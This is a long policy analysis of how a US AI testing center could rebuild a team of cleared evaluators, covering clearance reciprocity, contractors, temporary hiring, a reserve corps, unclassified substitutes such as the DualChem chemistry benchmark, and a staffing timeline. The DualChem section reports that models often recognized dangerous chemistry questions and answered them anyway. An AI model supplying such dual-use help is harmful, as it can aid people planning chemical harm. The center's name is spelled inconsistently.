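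That approach has had some success. In May and June 2025, four federal judges in Washington struck down Trump's orders against the law firms Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. The orders had required agencies to suspend the clearances of the firms' staff, among other penalties. The judges found that Trump had retaliated against the firms for their clients and causes, and the government appealed. In December 2025, Judge Amir Ali temporarily blocked the revocation of Zaid's clearance but left agencies free to suspend or revoke it for other reasons through their normal process.

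All of these plaintiffs were lawyers or law firms, who could point to the clients that had angered the administration. A tester would need similarly clear evidence of motive. Winning could also take too long to save a tester's job, because a tester cannot do classified work without a clearance. Zaid sued in May 2025 and waited more than seven months for a preliminary ruling.

A political revocation mainly blocks someone who has left from returning. Becker has no access to lose, but he could no longer rely on the 24-month rule, and cleared contractors would have difficulty hiring him. A revocation immediately ends the classified work of someone who has stayed, as it did for Nguyen. A cleared job outside government doesn't guarantee protection either, and the Krebs memorandum gives employers a reason to worry about hiring anyone the president has criticized.

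The risk is small for most people. The orders and lists named roughly 100 of the more than four million people with eligibility. But the risk is much higher for a senior official whose findings embarrass the White House than for a little-known engineer who has never spoken publicly about politics. Leaving government does not remove the risk, and may increase it for a tester who then criticizes the administration in public.

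## Moving a cleared expert from another agency

CAISI could avoid both a first-time investigation and a lapsed clearance by recruiting someone who already does cleared work at another agency. In two more fictional examples, Leah Morgan studies foreign hackers for the Defense Department and has Top Secret/SCI access, and David Osei is a weapons scientist with a Q clearance at Los Alamos, an Energy Department laboratory. In principle, the Commerce Department should be able to accept either person's eligibility within about a week, but they may wait much longer to read a classified test question.

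### What the receiving agency must accept

A 2004 law (*50 USC 435b*) requires every agency to accept the investigations and clearance decisions of every other authorized agency. Some have been slow to comply, and the Federation of American Scientists (2018) called their reluctance one of the "most vexatious" aspects of the clearance system.

Congress has returned to the problem several times. In 2013 it told the president to write a strategy for carrying out the law. In 2019 it set a goal, now in the U.S. Code, that by the end of 2021 agencies would recognize 90 percent of clearances at the same level within two weeks. It also ordered each department to report how many people waited more than two weeks after moving between its own offices, so lawmakers evidently expected delays even within a department.

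Security Executive Agent Directive 7 (SEAD 7), ODNI's *Reciprocity of Background Investigations and National Security Adjudications* (2018), sets the working rules. An agency must accept another agency's eligibility decision if it is at or above the level the new job requires. If the old investigation meets only part of the standard, the agency should order just the missing checks. It has five business days to decide from when its security office receives the case.

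When the old investigation and decision qualify, the new agency cannot ask for another full questionnaire, reopen the old file or start new checks. It can ask what has changed since the person last filled in the questionnaire, and look into those changes. Morgan might have to tell Commerce that she has married a French citizen, but she shouldn't have to list her old addresses again.

An agency that requires a polygraph must accept a recent one of the right type. If the person hasn't taken one, the agency must still make a preliminary decision on the transfer and then schedule the test.

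SEAD 7 lists seven exceptions:

| Exception | What it means for a transfer |
|---|---|
| New information suggests the person may no longer meet the standard | The agency can investigate the new information |
| The last investigation is more than seven years old | The agency can refuse, or accept and immediately start a reinvestigation |
| The earlier agency granted eligibility although the person fell short of the full standard | The agency can make its own judgment of the risk |
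| The person has served at least a year in prison on a longer sentence, left the military under dishonorable conditions, or is mentally incompetent, and the job involves SCI, a special access program or Restricted Data | The agency need not accept the decision, and the law bars the clearance without a written waiver |
| The Director of National Intelligence has approved extra requirements for the agency | The person must meet them |
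| The eligibility is interim, limited or for one occasion | The agency need not accept it |
| An agency has denied, revoked or suspended the person's eligibility | The person should normally wait at least a year after a denial or revocation |

The third exception could affect AI specialists whom an agency cleared despite troublesome foreign ties. The sixth means CAISI can't count on hiring a tester from another agency if that tester still has only an interim clearance.

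Outside these exceptions, only the Director of National Intelligence, who also settles disputes between agencies, can refuse a transfer. The directive gives the employee no right to challenge a refusal. INSA, an industry association for intelligence and national security, complained that the directive leaves agencies too much room for interpretation. For example, some intelligence agencies refused people whose reinvestigations were unfinished, even when nobody had found anything against them.

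### From the database to the first briefing

Suppose DCSA completed Morgan's investigation in 2022 and CAISSI now offers her a permanent job. Commerce's security office first looks for her record. According to GAO, agencies outside the Defense Department mainly use the Central Verification System database. The Defense Department has its own database, and intelligence agencies use a third, Scattered Castles, which officials can open only from a secure facility approved for SCI. In GAO's survey of 31 agencies, two had no access to Scattered Castles, which delayed or prevented transfers.

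The record may also be incomplete. Eleven agencies told GAO that the databases lacked details they needed, such as the final decision or whether the person had a break in service. Six said intelligence agencies did not enter polygraph information into Scattered Castles. If Morgan's Defense Department record doesn't appear there, Commerce has to contact a DCSA call center.

An official then checks Morgan's record against the seven exceptions and finds that her investigation is recent enough. If no exception applies, the Department of Commerce must accept her eligibility and record the decision within the five days. The department's *Investigative Reciprocity* is worded more weakly than the directive, stating that an agency "may" accept.

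Commerce also has to decide whether Morgan is suitable for the job itself. OPM (2026) has separate rules for reusing an investigation and reusing a decision on suitability or fitness. OPM officials told GAO that agencies could reuse such a decision only if the core duties of the two jobs matched, and that the databases did not record those duties. Testing an AI model is quite different from writing reports on hackers, so Commerce might have to review her old file to judge her suitability, even though SEAD 7 forbids it from reopening the security decision. OPM's 2025 guidance on missing suitability records should shorten this step for many people.

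The last step is to get Morgan access to compartments. Like any newcomer, she needs a nomination for each compartment before a security officer can brief her, even if she used the same intelligence in her old job. INSA found that some agencies judged the same investigation twice to the same standard, first for Top Secret and then for SCI. CAISSI should start the nominations before she leaves her old post.

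### Turning a Q clearance into Top Secret/SCI

Osei has a Q clearance and should not need a new background investigation to move to an agency that deals mainly in Top Secret, because both clearances require the same one. SEAD 7 counts eligibility for Restricted Data as national security eligibility, so its rules cover him. The Department of Energy also adopted the national standards for deciding clearance cases in a rule that took effect in January 2018. Commerce should therefore accept his eligibility on the same terms as Morgan's.

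SCI access is harder to get because a Q clearance does not give access to intelligence compartments. Osei would need the same nominations as Morgan, and possibly a polygraph. He also works for the contractor that runs Los Alamos, so he would probably need a new suitability decision if he became a federal employee.

Moving from a Top Secret clearance to a Q clearance involves the same kind of conversion. If Morgan needed to read the nuclear test questions, the Energy Department could reuse her investigation, but she could not see the weapons data until the department granted her a Q clearance.

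No agency appears to have published how long either conversion takes. In its 2025 audit, GAO could not check the Energy Department's count of transfers because some of the data were classified.

### Why two days and several months can both be true

The Performance Accountability Council reports that accepting an already vetted person took up to two days from April to June 2026. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Reciprocity in Security Clearance Policy* quotes an old House Intelligence Committee complaint that transfers took "months" for someone who moved from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the CIA but stayed in the same workspace. More recently, LawAI, which interviewed practitioners in government, industry and universities, listed honoring reciprocity among the reforms that would help agencies bring in AI experts quickly.

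The two-day figure covers only moves within the Defense Department. DCSA makes most of that department's clearance decisions, so it is usually accepting its own earlier decision. The figure doesn't cover Morgan's move to Commerce. It may not cover moves to or from the NSA either, since the council leaves the NSA out of its count of the Defense Department's cleared workforce. The council plans to cover the rest of the government once DCSA's new computer system can supply the data.

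The figure also covers only moves to a job at the same or a lower level. The official time under SEAD 7 excludes suitability decisions, polygraphs, any extra investigation and the wait for an old file. An agency that holds a file has ten business days to send it. Commerce could wait ten business days for Morgan's file, take five more to decide, and truthfully report a three-week transfer as taking five days. A polygraph backlog could extend the transfer to months.

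Congress noticed this gap and, in a 2022 law, told the Director of National Intelligence to measure how long a transfer between intelligence agencies takes, from the first request until the person may start work. The measure must include the polygraph, the suitability decision, the personnel office's review and the transfer of SCI access. That measure would be a far better guide to a tester's wait than the two-day figure, though it would still not cover a move from the Defense Department to Commerce.

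GAO's 2024 audit helps explain the delays. Seventeen of the 31 agencies surveyed said distrust of other agencies' vetting had at times affected their decisions, though 12 of the 17 said it "rarely" did. One agency objected that others granted Top Secret/SCI access without requiring a clean polygraph result. Some agencies reinvestigated people or judged their files again before accepting them, which ODNI officials said broke the rules.

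Bad records seem to cause more trouble. Twenty-eight agencies had found information missing from the databases, 19 of them more often than "rarely". Twenty-two named poor records as their biggest obstacle. Agencies often try to fill the gaps by phone. Thirty of the 31 had contacted other agencies about transfers, but ODNI officials gave GAO conflicting answers on whether such calls were part of the process. The Performance Accountability Council later acknowledged that agencies "too often" ask people for forms and fingerprints that the government already has.

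The contractors in GAO's survey were less negative. Of 109 with recent experience of transfers, 66 were somewhat or extremely satisfied. Their main complaint was a lack of information. Of the 48 who answered a question about delays, 40 said agencies rarely or never told them what was happening.

Neither survey was designed to represent the whole government, and the official data can't settle the matter. In its 2025 audit, GAO tried to check the transfer totals that six agencies had reported to ODNI, but three were missing. In July 2026, GAO was still urging ODNI to act on personnel vetting (Jamison, 2026, *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges*).

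CAISSI could reasonably plan on one to three weeks for Morgan's eligibility if both departments meet their deadlines. It should plan for a separate wait of unknown length for her compartments and any polygraph. Even a slow transfer would probably be shorter than the five to eight months Ana Ruiz would need for her first clearance.

### Borrowing the expert instead

CAISSI could also borrow Morgan on a detail, a temporary assignment during which she remains a Defense Department employee. Her home agency would remain responsible for her eligibility and continuous vetting, and she would have a job to return to. CAISSI would still need to arrange access to any new compartments.

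A temporary detail doesn't necessarily make the security paperwork faster. Under SEAD 7's quicker rule for official visits, the host must accept a visitor's active eligibility without asking for updated information, however old the investigation is. That rule excludes details, task forces and similar assignments, so the ordinary exceptions presumably apply to them. Morgan could visit CAISSI for a classified exercise with little delay, but a six-month assignment could raise the same questions as a permanent move. The directive doesn't say how long a visit can last.

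| | Permanent transfer | Detail | Official visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for her eligibility | Commerce | Defense Department | Defense Department |
| What Commerce may ask | What has changed since her last form | Probably the same as for a transfer | Nothing new |
| What the Defense Department loses | Morgan, until it can replace her | Her work until she returns | Her work during the visit |

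If Morgan transfers, her old office has to recruit a replacement. It would probably wait at least five months for a newcomer's Top Secret eligibility, then longer for access to the compartments. It could fill the post faster by taking a cleared analyst from a third agency, but that agency would then have the vacancy, and eventually some agency would have to clear a new person.

During a six-month detail, Morgan's old office loses about as much work as it would during the shortest likely wait for a replacement, but it gets her back with experience of testing AI models. It may have to keep paying her while she is away, unless CAISI agrees to cover her salary. CAISI has to find another analyst when she leaves, and she may have only just learned to write good tests by then.

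Whether the government as a whole gains depends on the person's previous job. If Osei already tests models at Los Alamos, moving him to CAISSI only shifts a tester from one team to another. Hiring an experienced tester from the NSA could set back the classified cyber benchmark that the agency helps to run. Morgan has never tested a model, so her move would add a tester, but her old office would lose an experienced analyst. The move could still be worthwhile if that office has five people with similar knowledge, but it could do more harm than good if she is the only expert there on a dangerous group.

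Short visits may be the best use of rare specialists' time. If CAISSI had a workspace approved for Restricted Data, Osei could spend two days a month there grading answers to nuclear questions and the rest of the month at Los Alamos. A longer loan would require one of the arrangements for borrowing people from outside government, because his employer is a contractor.

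## Testing with few cleared staff: contractors, reserves and unclassified substitutes

If CAISSI wants David Osei, the Los Alamos weapons scientist, for a year rather than two days a month, it can borrow him under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), which lets federal agencies take staff on loan from universities, nonprofits and FFRDCs, including the Energy Department's laboratories. Osei already has a Q clearance, but LawAI says such a loan usually takes three to six months to arrange, and sometimes a year, partly because the agency and the lender must negotiate an agreement.

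CAISSI might get results sooner by leaving Osei at Los Alamos and sending the test to him. It could also save his time for the questions that require him and have uncleared colleagues test the model on unclassified substitutes for classified questions.

### FFRDCs and national laboratories

LawAI considers federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) the government's most accessible source of AI security experts in the near term, because they employ many cleared citizens and already work under government contracts. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs several of the centers, does AI red-teaming, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory develops AI tools for the Defense Department. One person LawAI interviewed thought the national laboratories had a smaller shortage of AI staff than federal agencies, though the laboratories also had trouble recruiting.

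How soon a center could start depends on its contract. If the terms allow, an agency can redirect a cleared team to a new task, and an interviewee told LawAI that such terms are common. Placing a new order under an existing open-ended contract takes weeks, or at most one to two months. Setting up a new open-ended contract generally takes several months or more. Agencies can skip full competition when they face "unusual and compelling urgency", but CAISSI might struggle to argue that a shortage it has known about for months qualifies.

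The laboratories are the obvious place for nuclear tests because they already have the weapons scientists and classified computers. The defense centers are better suited to cyber tests. Some of these teams may have little practice in drawing out a frontier model's full ability. LawAI also doubts that FFRDCs have enough people to meet the government's needs on their own.

Contractors also can't fully replace the government's own testers. Procurement rules reserve "inherently governmental" decisions for federal employees, so a laboratory can run a test and advise on the result, but an official has to decide how the government responds. The agency must employ enough experts to check the contractor's work. If CAISSI lost its last cleared tester, nobody there could spot a badly designed test in a classified report from Los Alamos.

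In October 2026, Mingyan Liu proposed a more formal role for FFRDCs in the Federation of American Scientists paper on Executive Order 14409. The Defense Department would name some of them as third-party assessors of the classified cyber testing that the NSA now controls. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services. Liu suggests four candidates:

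- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
- MIT Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

Liu argues that these centers would be independent because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. They don't rely on AI developers for money and gain nothing from whether a model is labeled. This is a good argument that they are independent of developers, but not that they are independent of the NSA. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already pays them for other work. Liu considers the centers' working relationships with the agencies behind the benchmark an advantage, but these agencies are also the centers' customers, which gives the centers a reason to be lenient with them. An Energy Department laboratory would be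 more distant from the NSA.

Liu accepts that another reviewer would add time and cost, but considers this manageable because the centers already have contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. The 30-day limit on early access could still be a problem, because an assessor would have to work alongside the NSA rather than wait for it to finish.

### Temporary appointments

CAISSI could also bring outside experts onto its own staff for a short time. To find the best ways to do this in a crisis, LawAI interviewed current and former officials, consulted AI security experts outside government and studied public documents. It then compared the hiring rules on points such as whom an agency can hire, how long hiring takes, who pays and what work the person may do. "Schedule A" in the table is a set of exceptions to the normal competitive hiring process.

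| Route | LawAI's estimate | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Order under an existing contract | Weeks, at most one to two months | A suitable contract must already exist |
| Schedule A, critical hiring need | Possibly days or a couple of weeks in a crisis | 60 days of employment in any 12 months |
| Other Schedule A appointments | Weeks or months | Varies, for example 130 working days a year for university faculty |
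| Expert or consultant | Potentially fast, but internal reviews can slow it | The person can't do regular employees' work or fill in during staff shortages |
| IPA loan | Three to six months, up to a year | Closed to staff of for-profit companies |
| New open-ended contract | Several months or more | Little use unless agencies set it up in advance |
| Ordinary hiring | Months | Slow, and few experts want a permanent government job |

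These estimates vary in reliability. The figure for existing contracts is the judgment of people LawAI interviewed, while the one for loans comes from the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce. LawAI is also inconsistent about Schedule A. It gives weeks or months in its comparison of the routes, but warns in its summary that even the expedited routes routinely take three to six months. CAISSI should plan on the longer range.

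An IPA loan may therefore be no faster than ordinary hiring. But it reaches people who would never leave a university for good, and their home institution can keep paying some or all of their salary. Only existing contracts and critical-need appointments look clearly faster than ordinary hiring.

Consultants are banned from filling in during staff shortages, so a center that has lost testers cannot use them as replacements. The critical-need appointment has no such ban. CAISSI could use it to bring back Tom Becker, its former tester, for 30 days and extend him for another 30, long enough for one or two early-access reviews. It would first have to restore his clearance, which would take about a month if he had been away for less than two years.

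### Cleared employees of AI companies

Most of the experts at getting the best performance from frontier models work for the companies that build them. Many are foreign citizens, but LawAI reports that large technology companies often employ a higher proportion of US citizens, particularly in security jobs connected with government contracts. A company engineer with the right clearance could join a classified test as a contractor or through one of the temporary appointments other than an IPA loan.

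An AI company's engineer who takes a temporary post at CAISSI would be judging products that affect her own income. Suppose she works for OpenAI and owns shares in it. Federal criminal law bars government employees from working personally and substantially on a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or their outside employer's, so she almost certainly couldn't help decide whether an OpenAI model is dangerous. Testing an Anthropic model might also be a problem, since a damaging result could help OpenAI, and Anthropic would probably object to a competitor's engineer studying its unreleased work.

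CAISSI could make her a "special government employee", a status for people expected to serve no more than 130 days in a year. She could keep her company salary, but the criminal ban would still apply. Stock options count as a financial interest as soon as she receives them, even if she can't exercise them yet. Selling everything for a few weeks' work would make little sense to most people, but agencies can sometimes waive the ban in individual cases.

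Hiring her through a contractor would avoid most of these personal rules, though the government would still have to guard against the company's own conflicts of interest, such as using the work to win later contracts. She would also have the same financial reasons to favor OpenAI, so her judgment would be no more trustworthy.

A better arrangement is to let company engineers help with a test without controlling it. They could install the model on the classified network and teach government testers how to prompt it, while government or FFRDC staff chose the tasks and scored the answers. An engineer could still hold back the best methods, making the model look less capable than it is. CAISI's uncleared elicitation engineers could check for this by testing the same model on unclassified problems. If they got much better results than the company's methods did, the classified score would be suspect.

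### A reserve corps cleared in advance

LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. A program office in one federal agency would recruit experts from companies, universities, FFRDCs and nonprofits, and sponsor their clearances before any crisis. Members would keep their normal jobs and train together, perhaps twice a year. If the government called them up, they would serve as special government employees, with pay and job protection like those of military reservists.

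The clearances would be cheap. A first Top Secret clearance costs the sponsoring agency more than $5,000, so clearing 100 reservists would cost at least $500,000, about a twentieth of CAISSI's annual allocation. Training, pay and the program office would add much more.

It is less clear which agency should run the corps. CAISI understands the work but had only slightly more than 20 staff when LawAI wrote its report. The Department of Homeland Security has experience with emergencies, but several researchers at frontier AI companies told LawAI they would be less willing to join a program there. The Energy Department has many scientists and has long worked with outside experts, though responding to emergencies is not its main job.

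LawAI prefers that Congress create the corps, because only Congress can give it special flexibility on pay. OPM could probably authorize a simpler version sooner. Even if OPM acted in early 2027, members without clearances would need five to eight months to get Top Secret eligibility, so few of them could serve before autumn. The corps could start faster by enrolling former testers and FFRDC staff who are already cleared.

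Clearing reservists for a crisis that may never come also conflicts somewhat with the rule against granting eligibility without a foreseeable need. Scheduled exercises and a defined role for each member would help justify their clearances. Access to compartments could be harder to arrange, because an intelligence agency might refuse to brief reservists on its secrets until a crisis began. They would then be waiting for access just when the government needed them.

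Employers may also refuse to lend their staff. An academic told LawAI that universities can be reluctant to do so even in normal times and with plenty of notice. An AI company would have more reason to refuse if its own model had caused the crisis. Former officials warned that civilian reserves are prone to confusion about who is in charge unless members train together regularly.

A reserve would suit sudden bursts of work better than steady testing. A 30-day review has about 21 working days, so a reservist who served the full 130 days could take part in six reviews a year. Most employers would probably not release someone for that long every year. The reserve could help if three companies submitted models in the same month, but CAISSI or the NSA would still need permanent testers to maintain the questions and compare results over time.

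### Unclassified substitutes and DualChem

Uncleared staff can start work at once if their questions contain no secrets. CAISSI and Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, have worked together on one such set. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could help either a legitimate researcher or someone planning harm. Chemists wrote the questions, which cover subjects such as designing, making and purifying molecules. Reviewers with PhD-level expertise then checked each one.

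According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry as the subject, and its experts helped decide what the questions should cover. DualChem is unclassified, but Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them.

WMDP-Chem, an older test, is fully public, so anyone can run it. It has 408 multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to chemical weapons, and its creators left out anything they thought too sensitive to publish. The models in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) scored between 58.6 and 78.2 percent on it. A high score may partly reflect training on the questions, and it doesn't show whether a model would help someone who asked for dangerous advice.

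Scale tested more than 30 models on DualChem. On average they answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 percent. Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, whose scores rose from about 32 percent to about 48 percent with help from a model. That is a large improvement, but Scale's announcement doesn't give the number of participants.

The models often recognized that a question could be dangerous and answered it anyway. Sehwag told FedScoop that she had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they did not. *ChemGuard-MS* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 22 models. A model that pointed out that a chemical was regulated was not reliably more cautious when a separate task involved using it.

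These results are useful for judging safeguards, but they don't establish that DualChem could replace a classified test. To find out, cleared testers would have to run both tests on the same models. Suppose they tested 30 models and found that five crossed the classified danger threshold. If DualChem flagged eight models, including all five dangerous ones, CAISI could use it to decide which models the cleared team should examine. If it missed two of the five, it would be unsafe for that purpose, even if the two sets of scores matched closely overall.

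A close match could also be misleading. Newer models do better on almost every test, so their scores on both would rise together even if DualChem measured only general skill at chemistry. The testers should compare models of similar overall ability and see whether DualChem still distinguishes the dangerous ones. Scale did not mention any comparison with a classified test in its announcement. The government would also need a classified chemistry test for this comparison, and the June order calls only for a classified cyber test.

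A randomized trial gives another reason not to treat written answers as a measure of real danger. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks similar to those needed to build a virus. Of those with AI help, 5.2 percent completed the main tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. If the groups were about equal in size, four people succeeded with AI and five without it, which is too few to rule out a modest benefit. The models were also from mid-2025, and current ones are much more capable. But the trial shows that a model with strong benchmark scores does not necessarily make beginners better at laboratory work.

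Substitutes also become less useful as models improve. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology tasks are no longer a good measure of what new models can do. The harder tasks were still informative, and recent models had improved most on those. DualChem's best score leaves room for progress, but CAISSI should expect to replace the test's easier questions. Building a new test can also be slow. Scale and the center signed their agreement in February 2025 and published DualChem 20 months later, although they may not have spent all that time on it.

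The most important thing an unclassified substitute leaves out is knowledge of the enemy. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that testers should measure how much risk a model adds beyond the tools an attacker already has. DualChem can show that a model helps a chemistry graduate, but not whether it would help a particular foreign weapons program.

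Unclassified tests are most useful for saving cleared people's time. Uncleared staff could run DualChem and open cyber tests on every new model, and share some of that work with the British institute, as CAISI did for Kimi K3. Cleared analysts could then concentrate on models with high or surprising scores. They should also test a few low-scoring models each year to find out what the open tests missed. Nuclear weapons design would still need classified tests.

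### How the options compare

The times below assume that people already have the clearances their work requires.

| Option | How soon it could start | What it can test | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFRDC or laboratory under an existing contract | Weeks, up to two months | Nuclear weapons at the laboratories, mainly cyber at the defense centers | Strong from developers, weaker from the agency that pays |
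| FFRDCs as third-party assessors | After the Defense Department adopts the plan | The classified cyber benchmark | Strong from developers, weaker from the NSA |
| IPA loan | Three to six months, up to a year | Whatever the borrowed expert knows | Fairly strong, unless the lender has ties to a developer |
| Critical-need appointment | Days or weeks at best, possibly months | Whatever the expert knows, for up to 60 days a year | Depends on the person's other employer |
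| Cleared company employees | As soon as their contract or appointment allows | Mainly cyber, and drawing out a model's full ability | Weak for their employer's models and its rivals' |
| Reserve corps | Probably late 2027 for newly cleared members, then days | Any subject its members cover, in short bursts | Mixed, because many members would work for AI companies |
| Unclassified substitutes | At once if a test exists, perhaps more than a year if not | Chemistry, biology and open cyber tasks, but not weapons secrets | Depends on who writes the questions and runs the test |

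## How long a team takes to rebuild, and whether clearances set the pace

Contractors and unclassified tests can make up for missing testers, but CAISSI would still need a permanent team. Ana Ruiz's first clearance would take five to eight months, probably longer than any other step in hiring her. Even so, a faster clearance wouldn't necessarily produce a faster test.

A bottleneck here is a step that, if shortened, would bring forward the first complete classified evaluation. Suppose Ruiz's clearance takes 200 days, the secure computer for her test takes 300, and both start on the same day. Halving the clearance wait would not bring the test forward, because she would still have to wait for the computer. Getting the computer 50 days sooner would bring the test forward by 50 days.

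By contrast, when steps have to happen in order, a day saved on any of them shortens the total wait. DCSA can't investigate Ruiz until CAISSI has offered her the job, so if the test can't start without her, a faster offer or a faster investigation would let it start sooner.

### CISA's rebuilding

CISA, which shares responsibility for the classified cyber benchmark, is a useful public example of a security agency trying to replace lost staff. It had nearly 3,400 employees before the Trump administration's cuts, and roughly 1,000 had left by early June 2025 (Geller, 2025, *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far*).

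The plan to replace them came much later, in March 2026, when Nick Andersen, the acting director, proposed hiring about 300 people, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026). The White House's budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would instead eliminate nearly 900 more posts and cut more than $700 million.

In June, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress that CISA needed 2,800 people and promised to fill about 600 jobs. He also called the agency "about half-staffed", but with about 600 vacancies out of 2,800 posts, it would be almost four-fifths staffed.

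On September 9, Andersen told reporters that CISA had screened and hired about 250 people who were still waiting for their clearances (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). Operational teams and regional staff had priority. A headline the next day, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026), suggested that they would arrive soon.

It isn't clear that they have. In November, Representative James Walkinshaw put CISA's staff at roughly 2,200, according to Newsroom America's *Walkinshaw Presses DHS Secretary on CISA Staffing After Nationwide Outages* (2026). Mullin's June figures imply the same number, so the agency may have grown little in five months. But Walkinshaw is a Democratic critic of the cuts, his figure is rounded, and it may leave out recent arrivals. At a hearing that week, he had asked Mullin how many fully onboarded employees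 CISA had, and Mullin could not give a number.

CISA has also had no Senate-confirmed director since Trump returned to office, according to the Associated Press' *Takeaways from Mullin's House testimony on cyber outages* (2026). Starks (2026) reported in *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?* that Andersen was close to the legal limit of 210 days as acting director in early November, and there was no sign of a nominee. Leaders of both parties on the House Homeland Security Committee praised him, and a former department official credited him with improving morale.

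More information may come from Congress. In August, Democrats asked GAO to examine how the cuts had affected CISA, and after the midterm elections House Democrats promised their own investigation (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dem lawmakers vow inquest into CISA cuts, intel policy*).

Clearances were holding up the 250 recruits, but they explain less than half of CISA's shortage. If all 250 had received clearances on the day Andersen spoke, the agency would have had about 2,450 people, still 350 short of Mullin's target. CISA had not yet reached the clearance stage for those 350 jobs. It also spent much of the nine months between the reported loss of 1,000 people and the plan to hire 300 waiting for a decision to rebuild. Those nine months were longer than the 243 days that Kyzer reports for a contractor's first Top Secret clearance.

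The case is a weaker guide to a small AI team. Andersen wants generalists who "can pivot from day to day", according to Geller (2026), in *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*. CAISSI needs a few specialists who can't easily cover for one another, so one slow clearance could stop a test. But it would have only a handful of people to clear, and could give each clearance more attention.

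CISA has not said how long the 250 had been waiting, what level of clearance they needed or whether any of them would test AI models. Some may have been able to start early. The Performance Accountability Council reports that the Department of Homeland Security doubled its preliminary determinations for High-tier posts in the spring of 2026, but that figure covers the whole department.

### Delays other than clearances

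The average federal hire took 101 days in fiscal 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. The administration has since told agencies to bring that below 80. Specialist jobs are no quicker. GAO, the federal audit agency, took about 103 days to fill posts it considers critical, including those in information technology management, according to its inspector general. CAISI could use a special hiring route, but most of those also take months.

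A lack of money can delay the start of hiring, and salaries matter far more than the cost of clearances. If each member of a twelve-person team cost $250,000 a year in pay and benefits, the team would use $3 million of CAISSI's $10 million allocation. Federal pay limits can also cause delays, because CAISSI may have to start the 101 days again if a candidate turns down its offer for a better-paid job at an AI company.

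Conflict-of-interest rules may require a recruit to sell shares in an AI company. No agency appears to have published how long resolving such a conflict usually takes. Ethics officials can work on it while DCSA investigates the recruit, so it delays a newcomer only if it takes longer than the clearance. It is more likely to delay someone like Tom Becker, the former tester, if he has spent his time away at an AI company, because restoring his clearance would take only about a month.

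Setting up secure rooms and computers could take longer than any other step. There is no published average for how long it takes to prepare a classified network to run a frontier model. If CAISSI had to buy a new system, choosing a vendor under federal purchasing rules could take up to two years. Borrowing space at the NSA or an Energy Department laboratory would avoid most of that delay, but CAISSI would depend on its host. The Associated Press described several unrelated outages, including a November 2026 disruption to a classified internal communications network at the NSA.

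CAISSI also needs a model to test. By May 2026 it had agreements with five developers, and if those remain in force, getting a model may take no time. A new agreement would have to settle who can handle the model on a classified network and what the developer learns about the results. How long such negotiations take is not public.

New staff then need training. Leah Morgan, the Defense Department analyst, would have to learn how to test a model, while an engineer from an AI company would have to learn how foreign hackers work. Both can practice on unclassified tests while they wait for access, which shortens the training they need afterward.

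### A timeline for the team of twelve

Suppose CAISSI has the money and permission to rebuild the sample team on January 4, 2027, and starts recruiting for every vacancy that day. The twelve posts are filled as follows:

| Group | Posts |
|---|---|
| Three who stayed | Team lead, one elicitation engineer, statistician |
| Three returners | Becker as classified-systems engineer, the biological and chemical threat analyst, the test-software engineer |
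| Two transfers | Morgan as cyber threat analyst, David Osei as nuclear weapons scientist |
| Four new hires | Ruiz as cyber task writer, the nuclear test engineer, the second elicitation engineer, the biologist |

The first evaluation is a cyber test. Becker has done this work before, so he writes the classified questions as well as running the network. The test therefore needs three people with Top Secret/SCI access: the lead, Morgan and Becker.

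| Step | Days | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting, up to the offer | 101 | Sourced, from the average MeriTalk reports |
| First Top Secret or Q clearance | 200 | Estimated from published averages |
| Restoring a returner's eligibility | 30 | Estimated from the 24-day average for interim decisions |
| Accepting a transfer's eligibility | 21 | Estimated from official deadlines |
| Getting access to compartments | 45 | Assumed |
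| Installing the model on an existing classified network | 120, from the first day | Assumed |
| Writing, running and reporting the first test | 90 | Assumed |
| Training a new hire after access | 60 | Assumed |

The 200 days for a first clearance is near the middle of the five-to-eight-month range for Ruiz. It is also close to the government-wide average of 205 days for High-tier cases in late 2025, according to Jones in *Why a Cleared Req Sits Open for 90 Days*. That average excludes the slowest tenth of cases. The 101 days for recruiting may be too long, because the average for a federal hire probably includes some steps after the offer.

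Becker receives his offer on day 101, regains his eligibility on day 131 and gets into his compartments on day 176. Morgan is ready on day 167, and the model has been on the network since day 120. Becker, Morgan and the lead then spend 90 days on the test and finish on day 266, in late September 2027.

Ruiz also receives her offer on day 101, but her clearance takes until day 301 and her compartments until day 346. The team reaches full strength when she finishes training on day 406, in mid-February 2028. Her clearance is the longest step in the plan, but it doesn't delay the first test, which can go ahead without her.

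The table below shows the effect of changing some of the inputs. "Faster vetting" halves the time for first clearances, reinstatements and transfers, but not for compartments, whose owners make their own decisions. "None retained" means new hires replace the three people who stayed.

| Case | First classified test finished | Full strength |
|---|---|---|
| Three retained | Day 266, late September 2027 | Day 406, mid-February 2028 |
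| Three retained, faster vetting | Day 251, mid-September 2027 | Day 306, early November 2027 |
| Three retained, hiring twice as fast | Day 216, early August 2027 | Day 356, late December 2027 |
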